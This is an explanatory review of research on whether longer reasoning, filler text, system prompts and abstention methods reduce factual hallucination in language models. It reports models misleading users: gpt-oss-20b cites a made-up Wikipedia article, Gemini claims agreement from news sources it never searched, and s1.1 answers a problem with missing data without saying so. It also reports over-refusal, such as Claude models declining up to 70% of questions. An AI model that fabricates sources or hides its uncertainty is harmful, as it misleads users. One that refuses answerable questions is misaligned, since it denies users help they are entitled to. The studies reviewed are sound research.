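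In one FRAMES example, gpt-oss-20b had to name the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. The model declined to answer at low effort, but at high effort it misdated *Wonderlands* to 2024, picked a game from 2014, and cited a made-up Wikipedia article to support a villain called "The Ark". Late in its reasoning it considered that *Wonderlands* might date from 2022, but it rejected that date and returned to The Ark. The 2022 date would have led to *Borderlands 2* and the correct answer, Handsome Jack.

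Gemini 2.5 Flash also made up sources. When asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006, it answered "I don't know" with a budget of 256 tokens. With 512 tokens, the summary of its thinking described CNN and *The New York Times* as agreeing on $2 million, although the model had no search tool. The correct figure was $3,000.

These examples show how a model can come to state a guess confidently, but not how often this accounts for the extra errors. It is also unclear whether the invented memories caused the final answer or only accompanied it. Researchers could test this by deleting these memories from the chain-of-thought and checking whether the model then declined to answer.

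### Changing the prompt and the questions

The instruction to abstain when unsure might have affected the results, so Zhao, Hooi and Ng repeated the SimpleQA test on four models without it. Longer thinking still did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce wrong answers. GPT-5 and o3-mini barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved at first and then got worse.

Removing the instruction had a larger effect than changing the thinking time. Without it, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to over 90% of questions, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to over 70%. With the instruction and its normal amount of thinking, Qwen3-8B answered far less often, getting 30.0% of questions wrong and 3.3% right. About nine in ten of its answers were therefore still false.

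The same sentence made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 too cautious. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in 2025, when Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in its hallucination tests. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 25.9% of SimpleQA correctly at its smallest thinking budget. A model that declines more than 80% of questions can answer less than 20% correctly, so if that rate held on SimpleQA, the instruction must have prevented some correct answers.

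The main results also held on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions with fewer duplicated sources and a better balance of topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception on accuracy, and both it and GPT-5 mini gave more wrong answers the longer they thought. The first version of *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, which tested 12 models on two benchmarks, reached the same conclusion.

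A further test gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions, with and without a search tool. With search, which gave the model new information to reason about, longer thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve accuracy, and wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

### Newer models and conflicting results

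All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is less complete. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, publishes scores for the same model at several effort settings. In March 2026, it listed GPT-5 at 37.4% accuracy on low effort and 38.9% on medium. In April, it listed GPT-5.5 at 56% on high and 57% on extra-high. Its latest scores for Claude Fable 5.1 are 67% on extra-high and 68% on maximum. The two newer models answer many more questions correctly than GPT-5, but extra effort near the top of the range still adds only about a point.

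Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the newer models also guess more. The benchmark's main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is a partial check. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 44 on high effort and 43 on extra-high, so any additional correct answers did not outweigh the additional wrong ones.

Two other papers varied thinking time on different tasks. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on a simulated grid world, where the benchmark defines what is true. GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked for numerical estimates of quantities such as health statistics, and found no significant overall trend in error as effort increased. The models also gave ranges that should have contained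 the true value 95% of the time, but no combination of model and effort exceeded 44%. Neither task closely resembles recalling an obscure date, but both results suggest that longer thinking does not reliably reduce false or overconfident answers.

By contrast, *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better factual accuracy in smaller models. But besides longer thinking, its method uses a knowledge graph (a structured collection of facts) and training on reasoning traces. Both additions can give a small model information it lacked, so the result doesn't contradict the information bound.

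A result for gpt-oss-20b, one of the models Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested, is harder to reconcile with their findings. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about plausible but invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The only good response is to decline or to say that the thing doesn't seem to exist. On every type of question Jung and Gonen compared, gpt-oss-20b gave fewer made-up answers at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. When asked when an invented term originated, for example, it made up an answer 55.0% of the time at low effort and 30.5% at medium effort.

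Part of this fall may come from how Jung and Gonen counted. They included only runs that reached a final answer, and at medium effort gpt-oss-20b often hit the length limit first. If many of those runs would have ended in an invented answer, the true improvement is smaller. The tests also differ in ways that could matter. The name "entermolecule chemistry" can itself give reasons to doubt that the subject exists. Mylopoulos, however, is a real person who became an AAAI fellow, and nothing in the question about the year suggests that the model lacks the answer. Asking gpt-oss-20b about real and invented subjects with the same prompt, and counting its unfinished runs, would help show which difference matters.

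## When thinking first recovers a fact the model has stored

The experiment with 14 reasoning models mostly made models that were already thinking think for longer, and their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy improves more when a model goes from not thinking to thinking. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on simple factual questions and provides the strongest evidence that a chain-of-thought can help a model recall facts it otherwise fails to produce.

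They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so its stored knowledge is the same whether or not it reasons.

The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, and the other came from four of the templates in EntityQuestions: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and who someone is married to. Each template has a wide range of possible answers, so lucky guesses should be rare. Few of the questions require a model to combine facts, and 903 of the 1,000 in SimpleQA-Verified are labeled single-step.

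The models answered each question up to 100 times in each mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. The researchers scored them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* samples are all wrong. If a model gets a question right in 3 of 100 samples, its pass@1 is 3%, its pass@10 is 27% and its pass@100 is 100%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* with a large *k* shows whether the model can produce the answer at all.

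Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, often by more as *k* grew. It nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at high *k*. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes likely answers more likely and can also produce answers the model would almost never reach without it.

Some of Qwen's gain may come from its sampling settings, which followed the developer's recommendations. The model chose each token from the most likely options that together made up 80% of the probability with reasoning off, and 95% with reasoning on. The tighter limit keeps rare answers from appearing, and pass@100 depends heavily on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes, so a difference in settings can't explain its gains.

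The gains do not seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement in pass@k, giving more weight to larger values of *k*. By this measure, reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions to rule out a moderate difference. Weaker models improved more, partly because the measure is relative, so a five-point gain counts for more when the starting point is low.

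### Extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless

A chain-of-thought gives a model more text to draw on and more computation before it answers. To test the computation alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, the model's single-try accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

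This is possible because a language model performs computation at every token, and later tokens can use the results from earlier ones. Even a meaningless sentence therefore lets the model do more computation before it answers.

Gemini might also have done better simply because Google had trained it more in reasoning mode. To check, the researchers ran it in that mode with "Let me think" written only once. Gemini scored higher when the phrase was repeated, so the extra length did help.

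For one question, Gemini had to give the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, it answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but answered incorrectly after a single "Let me think." The filler contains nothing about Pennington, so unless the answer was a lucky guess, the year came from the weights, as the information bound implies.

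On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler raised the summary score until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, but the score fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. The score combines results from up to 100 attempts, so the best length for a single answer may differ.

No amount of filler matched real reasoning over many attempts, but the difference was small on a single attempt. Real reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped 25 questions from the first and 39 from the second for a separate analysis. The missing questions make the comparison inexact, but filler seems to account for most of the single-attempt gain.

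Prompting a model without this training to write "Let me think." a few hundred times may not give the same benefit. Gekhman and colleagues cite early studies in which filler had no effect, and later ones in which models used it after explicit training.

### Related facts can lead to the answer

The content of the reasoning also helped. On these questions, Gemini tended to list possible answers, describe searches it would run, or recall related facts, and it rarely worked through a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues call the benefit of recalling related facts factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

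With reasoning off, Gemini named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the model the rest as context with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

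They repeated this procedure across both sets of questions:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the factual statements from each piece of reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered again with the remaining facts, either as context with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning with reasoning on.

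In both modes, pass@k was much higher with the facts than with filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with a short list of facts worked as well as keeping the full reasoning.

The third step left some mentions of the correct answer in the lists, which could have served as hints. The researchers then removed every fact containing the answer and tested the model with reasoning off. The benefit shrank, but the model still did clearly better with the facts than with the filler. Even these lists came from reasoning that may already have reached the answer, so the answer's influence on which facts the model mentioned is hard to remove completely.

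In this experiment the model generated its own hints. A developer who asks a model to recall facts about a subject before answering hopes for the same effect. This can work for a question about a king of Nepal, because the model has probably learned the whole list of kings. For a stranger's birthday, the model may have learned no related facts, and any it has learned are unlikely to indicate the date.

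### Invented facts make a correct answer less likely

The model can also invent the related facts, as gpt-oss-20b did when asked about Mylopoulos's fellowship. To find out how often invented facts accompany a failed answer, Gekhman and colleagues took 100 samples of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning for each question and had a second copy of the model, with web search, judge each fact separately.

They set aside reasoning that contained no facts or only uncheckable ones, and divided the rest by whether it included at least one false fact:

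| Questions | Correct answers when all facts were true | Correct answers when at least one fact was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could arise because obscure questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples of each kind. They plotted accuracy after reasoning with false facts against accuracy after reasoning without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts reduce accuracy.

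This supports their conclusion less firmly than the raw percentages might suggest. The shares come from as few as ten samples of a kind, so they contain random error, which can flatten a fitted line even if false facts do no harm. The fact-checker also had instructions to mark a statement as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it may have counted some true but obscure facts as inventions. Because the researchers did not insert false facts themselves, an invented fact may sometimes be a sign that recall has already failed rather than the cause.

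Auditing the recalled facts could also help developers choose among a model's answers. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues kept only reasoning traces that contained recalled facts, all of them correct. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts required web search, which a developer could use to look up the answer instead.

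### Adding "think step-by-step" to a model that already reasons

Developers change prompts more often than they replace a model's reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the phrase "think step-by-step" on four reasoning models. The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and Google searches from Natural Questions without access to documents. A separate model extracted one answer from each response, and that answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted one. For the three open models, Ma and Hewitt also measured accuracy with the reasoning suppressed.

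| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Default reasoning | Reasoning with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
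| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |

Suppressing the reasoning lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points, while adding the phrase raised them by an average of 0.8. The phrase helped slightly in all eight comparisons, but only half of the gains were statistically significant. For gpt-oss-20b, the gain of 1.1 points on TriviaQA was significant, but the gain of 1.3 on Natural Questions was not.

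Ma and Hewitt argue that these models reason well about mathematics by default but not about their own knowledge, because developers trained their reasoning on mathematics and code. They report as evidence that the phrase lowered scores on a mathematics test for three of the models. GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, was an exception. Its mathematics score rose by 1.2 points, more than its score on either set of factual questions, so its benefit from the phrase was not specific to recall.

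They also trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On the harder SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference too small to be significant. This is probably because a model of this size has learned few of the obscure facts in SimpleQA, so better recall can add few correct answers.

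The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens compared with the original's 94. When it succeeded where the original failed, it often stated the right answer earlier rather than reasoning in more depth. The reward gave no credit for a wrong answer or an abstention, so it encouraged guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do.

### A survey that reports a much larger effect

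Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, report that chain-of-thought prompts significantly reduce hallucinations. In their experiments, five open models made errors in 18.1% of responses to chain-of-thought prompts and 38.3% of responses to deliberately vague or misleading prompts.

The tasks were not chosen to test facts that the models lacked. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, such as whether polar bear liver is safe to eat. The QAFactEval and CohS datasets concern whether a summary agrees with its source, so the facts are in the text the model summarises. HallucinationEval covers errors in several domains. Some questions may have asked for facts that a model never learned, but the survey does not separate them from the rest.

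The sample prompts also differ in the answers they contain. The vague prompt suggests a wrong one, "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", while the chain-of-thought prompt includes the right one, "The capital is Bern." If the prompts in the experiment resembled these, the difference in error rates partly reflects the answers given in the prompts. It would then be weak evidence about whether reasoning can recover a stored fact, and no evidence about facts the model lacks.

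The survey's examples of corrected errors also involve well-known facts. Mistral 7B placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin when given a vague prompt, but correctly placed it in Paris when given a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Mistakes about facts the model can recall

A model can answer a question wrongly under one prompt even when it reliably recalls the fact under another. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, collects such errors. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in all six attempts, but it answered "Arctic fox" under a prompt asking for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

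The demand for accuracy may not have caused these errors, because the new prompt also included only one example question with an answer, while the original included three. Prompts written in the voice of a hesitant user produced similar error rates, between 4% and 13% depending on the model and questions. Still, asking for accuracy did little to stop the models from giving wrong answers to questions they already knew how to answer.

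Simhi and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activations. They calculated the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, and added it while the model was responding. On TriviaQA questions with a prompt demanding accuracy, this corrected 17–20% of the errors on facts the models had previously recalled, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions they had failed all six times. Steering adds no outside facts, so this is further evidence that changing how a model uses its knowledge helps mainly when the model has that knowledge.

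A natural safeguard is to have the model abstain when it is uncertain. In the earlier paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways, including the probability a model gave to the start of its answer and how much its answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts, the model's certainty was above the threshold, so a model that abstained only below it would still have made those errors.

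The threshold for "high certainty" can be fairly low in these results, such as a probability of about 0.5 for one version of Mistral-7B. But the version trained to follow instructions gave a probability of at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its wrong answers. Many of the confident errors also recurred when Simhi and colleagues changed the prompt, which suggests that they were not just random. In *HACK*, prompting methods, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer, were the least effective at catching these confident errors.

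### Declining when different lines of reasoning disagree

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, use extra reasoning to decide whether a model should answer at all. Their method, aspect-based causal abstention, has the model consider a question from several angles, or "aspects", and compares the results:

1. Two copies of the model, one proposing aspects and the other criticising them, agree on up to five. For "Who invented the light bulb?", they included official filings and patent disputes.
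2. For each aspect, the model writes two chains-of-thought and samples four answers based on them.
3. A formula weights each aspect by its relevance and by how probable the model found the answers.
4. A program converts the answers into vectors and measures how far apart they are. If they disagree too much, the model declines and explains the conflict. If they are close to phrases such as "I don't know", it declines for lack of knowledge. Otherwise, it combines them into one answer.

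On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt declined 40 of about 84 questions that have no definite answer. With the new method it declined 81, and its accuracy on the other questions rose from 88.0% to 90.9%. The share it correctly declined rose less on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, from 27.6% to 38.5%, and on unanswerable exam questions, from 42.0% to 52.2%. An existing method in which three agents assess the question reached 63.2% on those exam questions.

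The aspects accounted for only part of the improvement on TruthfulQA. Without them, the rest of the pipeline still declined 82.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 47.6% for the plain prompt and 96.4% for the full method. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 83.6%, so the aspects seem to have helped the model decline more selectively.

These tests mostly use questions that nobody can settle, rather than facts a model hasn't learned. Kalai's birthday has a definite answer, and considering the question from several angles may not reveal that the model hasn't learned it. If the model invents the same date each time, the answers will agree and the method will accept them. Nguyen and colleagues identify false facts generated by the model as the main cause of failure. Their method also takes far more computation than adding a sentence to a system prompt, because it generates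 up to 30 texts per question in addition to the debate about aspects.

### Why reasoning can help when longer reasoning does not

The results for gpt-oss-20b show how reasoning can help a model even if longer reasoning doesn't. In Ma and Hewitt's test, reasoning raised the model's accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points, though it averaged only 94 tokens. In the 14-model experiment, the model already reasoned at its lowest setting, and longer reasoning mainly added wrong answers.

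These results come from different questions, so we can't plot them on a single curve. But GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA alone, where most of its gain in accuracy came between almost no thinking and low effort. A short chain-of-thought can provide the computation and related facts that the model needs to recall an answer. Once the model has recalled what it can, further text helps it recall little else and gives it more opportunities to justify a guess.

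Pass@k does not count the false answers that users receive. Suppose a model never learned someone's birthday and, with reasoning off, says "I don't know" in all 100 samples. Its pass@100 is zero, and it has given no false answers. If reasoning leads it to name a random date each time, its expected pass@100 rises to 24%, the chance that at least one of the 100 dates is right, but almost every user would receive a false answer.

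Guessing works even better when fewer answers are plausible. A model that picks at random from ten plausible years will almost certainly hit the right one within 100 attempts. A high pass@100 is therefore not enough to show that a model had stored the answer, particularly for questions like the one about Pennington. The single-try gains are better evidence of recall, because a wider spread of guesses does not by itself make one attempt more accurate.

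Single-try accuracy does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 7 more SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly out of every 100. If it had previously answered all 7 wrong, users would receive 7 fewer false answers. But if it had previously declined 20 questions and now answered all of them, getting 7 right, users would receive 13 more false answers. Neither the accuracy figures that Gekhman and colleagues report nor Ma and Hewitt's scores distinguish between these outcomes.

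## System prompts that tell the model it may decline to answer

Longer reasoning changes how often a model answers, but only as a side effect. Developers can try to change this directly by writing in the system prompt that the model may decline. Such an instruction is worth having if it removes many wrong answers and few correct ones. Most tests of it measure the drop in wrong answers better than the loss of correct ones.

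### An "unsure" option in 2023

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on about 18,000 closed-book questions covering films, books, academic research and general knowledge. Their prompt told the model to answer briefly, or to write "unsure" if it was not confident, and showed one example of each. Without the "unsure" option, ChatGPT's share of wrong answers was 13 percentage points higher on 150 questions checked by hand.

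That figure doesn't show how many correct answers the option to decline prevented, but another of their tests gives some idea. They kept the option but replaced the example of an answered question with one in the same form as the question being asked, and ChatGPT answered more often. On the least popular subjects, correct answers rose from 9.5% to 15.4% of all questions and wrong answers from 10.5% to 20.2%. Nearly four in ten of the extra answers were right, so the original prompt had probably prevented correct answers as well as wrong ones.

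With the same prompt, some models declined most questions and others almost none:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "Unsure" or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% |
| ChatGPT | 20.3% | 14.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA 33B | 18.2% | 80.0% | 1.8% |

Sun and colleagues suspect that the differences come from how developers fine-tuned the models. GPT-4 also declined more often where it had less knowledge, on 36% of questions about the most popular subjects and 65% of those about the least popular. Llama 2 declined between 53% and 56% of questions at every level of popularity, although its accuracy fell from 16.2% for the most popular subjects to 6.1% for the least popular. The option to decline therefore worked partly as intended for GPT-4, but 46% of the answers it did give about the least popular subjects were false.

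### Twenty datasets and six reasons to decline

The broadest test of abstention comes from Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, ran 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds:

- **Answer unknown:** which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
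- **Stale:** the current audience score of the latest season of a television series.
- **Subjective:** who the most innovative living inventor is.
- **Underspecified context:** what a university holds every February, with a passage that doesn't mention February.
- **Underspecified intent:** when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, without the name of the team.

They counted a response as an abstention if it declined, asked for clarification, corrected a false premise, or answered with enough caveats. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every response. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, and two larger models did no better than 89%. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This could have biased the judge towards the expected verdict.

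The main score is recall, which measures how often a model abstained when it should have. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. Scores varied widely between datasets. Most models did almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions, but some scored near zero on MediQ, where they were asked to pick a medical answer without any details of the patient. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

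### What the system prompt changed

Kirichenko and colleagues then gave the models a system prompt that encouraged abstention. The prompt, which is much longer than the single sentence many developers use, describes an assistant that has no tools and whose knowledge ends in December 2023. It tells the model to respond "I don't know" instead of guessing if there is too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. It also tells the model to pick a multiple-choice option only if it has enough information to do so.

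The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues plot the increase but give no number for it in their text, and they assess the prompt's downside only by reporting no "significant degradation in abstention precision". Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fell on questions calling for one, so it is a poor measure of how many correct answers are lost because of the prompt. For example, if a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions and declines 70 of the first and 4 of the second, its precision is 95%. If a new prompt raises those numbers to 90 and 8, needless refusals double but precision falls only to 92%.

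The prompt also names several of the situations the benchmark tests. A model that asks which team the user means may just be following the instruction to ask for clarification. This behavior is useful in a product, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave in situations the developer didn't foresee.

Kirichenko and colleagues think the prompt is unlikely to fix the underlying weakness, which they describe as a lack of reasoning about uncertainty. They base this claim mainly on how reasoning models behave. They did not test it directly, for instance with a kind of unanswerable question that the prompt leaves out.

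### Reasoning training reduced abstention

Two of the reasoning models in the benchmark have a close counterpart without reasoning training, which allows a direct comparison:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model trained from it | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

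The average drop of 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report is in percentage points (20 for the first pair and 28 for the second). The models lost about 30% and 39% of their correct abstentions, respectively, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most.

One of these questions is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is three metres above the ground. The researchers had removed the rest of the problem, including the ladder's length. The chain-of-thought from s1.1 mentioned the missing information several times and raised the possibility that "the user forgot to include the ladder's length". The model then tried lengths of five and six metres, worked backwards from the four options, and wrote that it was "going in circles". Its final answer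 was option B, 6√2 metres per second, and did not mention the missing length.

To see how common such doubts were, the researchers had the judge read the chain-of-thought as well as the final answer. Recall rose, but precision fell because the models' reasoning also contained doubt about questions they could answer. The fall was particularly large for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Making a model decline whenever its reasoning contains doubt would therefore lose correct answers too.

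Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards favour definite, confident answers. They checked this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. In the last stage, the developers rewarded answers that a program could verify. Average recall fell from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. These drops fit the explanation but are far smaller than 24 points, so this evidence suggests that the reward accounts for little of the effect.

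Part of the larger drop may come from the test procedure. The researchers stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:" before letting the model continue, which encourages it to answer. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions that called for abstention, the same as Llama 3.3. OpenAI has not published a version of o1 without reasoning training, so we can't tell whether that training lowered its score.

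Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but abstention stayed the same on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Changing o1's effort setting had no consistent effect. Similarly, in the 14-model experiment, longer thinking made some models answer more often and others less.

### Has the model answered a different question?

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by researchers at MIT and IBM, explains such failures differently. It argues that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. In the ladder example, s1.1 supplied a length and solved the resulting problem instead. If this is right, the chain-of-thought should reveal which question the model was answering.

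Their method, called trace inversion, checks for this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The model receives only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that it most likely responds to.
3. Three tests compare the reconstruction with the original. One measures the similarity of the two sentences numerically, one asks the model to compare their intent and context, and one uses a separate safety model to check whether the original supports the reconstruction. If most of them find a mismatch, the system declines.

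For the ladder problem, a reconstruction that mentioned a five-metre ladder would reveal the invented detail. Subtler changes are harder to detect. One test question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, and asked who was not comfortable using the phone. gpt-oss-120b reconstructed this as who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which turns a question about two people into one about a stereotype. The numerical comparison did not detect the difference, but the safety model did.

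Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as right if the model answered when its answer would be correct or abstained when its answer would be wrong. Trace inversion made the right decision 70–76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 52–65% for the best of five existing methods. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to those five methods lowered each one's overall score by 1.6 to 2.5 points.

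Trace inversion ranked first in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The three exceptions were all on tests that depend heavily on knowledge, one on the MMLU exam and two on Knowledge Crosswords, which requires reasoning over several facts. The method still won most comparisons on those two datasets, so this is only a hint that it is weaker on such tests, but there is a plausible reason it would be. If a model invents a date for Adam Kalai's birthday, its reasoning is still about Kalai's birthday, so the reconstructed question will match the original and the method will accept the date.

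### Questions that nobody can answer

AbstentionBench is a limited test of missing knowledge for the same reason. Like the tests of aspect-based causal abstention, it mostly uses questions that nobody can answer. A careful reader can often see this from the wording, but the wording of a question about Kalai's birthday gives no sign that a model lacks the answer.

FreshQA, one of the 20 datasets, comes closer to testing missing knowledge. It contains questions whose answers change, and Kirichenko and colleagues treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024. The answers existed, but the models could not have learned them because their training data ended earlier. Llama 3.1 8B abstained 95% of the time on the stale group, which includes FreshQA, compared with 79% on questions with unknown answers and 53% on questions with false premises. In a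 shorter version of the benchmark, with 100 questions per dataset, it abstained on stale questions only 74% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on which questions the test includes.

Even 95% doesn't mean that the model recognised each missing fact. Words such as "current" and "most recent" are clues that the answer may have changed. The judge could also accept an approximate answer as an abstention if it came with a disclaimer about the model's training date, so an out-of-date answer could count as one. Models with higher accuracy on FreshQA tended to abstain less, which suggests that knowing more of the recent facts does not make a model more cautious about the ones it lacks.

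ALCUNA, the other close case, asks about real and fictional species and supplies data on related ones. No model can have learned about the fictional species, so it should decline to answer unless the supplied data are sufficient. Kirichenko and colleagues place ALCUNA among the questions with underspecified context, where Llama 3.1 8B abstained 69% of the time. That figure also covers mathematics problems, medical cases and reading passages, and in ALCUNA too the model can check the supplied data for the answer.

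All 20 models predate GPT-5. Developers have since trained some models to decline much more often, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini show, so the scores themselves are out of date.

### An instruction compared with a gate

An instruction to abstain relies on the model to notice that it lacks support for an answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared this with a gate, a separate program that withholds an answer if it seems poorly supported. The gate computes a score from three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

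$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

*A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. *P* is how similar the answer's wording stays when the question is rephrased. *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text, or zero if there is no text. The gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Only one answer in three agrees with any "majority", so *A* is 1/3, and *C* is 0 because there was no document. Even with a perfect *P* of 1, *S* would be 0.556, just high enough for the gate to block the answer. If the model had given the same wrong date every time, *A* and *P* would both be 1, *S* would be only 0.33, and the gate would have let the answer through.

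Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. For four kinds, the supplied text contained the answer, left it out, gave two contradictory answers, or covered the right topic without the needed fact. Questions of the fifth kind were unanswerable and came with a demand for a confident reply. A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and supplied no text.

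| Model | Measure | Plain prompt | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wrong answers, 50 questions | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Wrong answers, 50 questions | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
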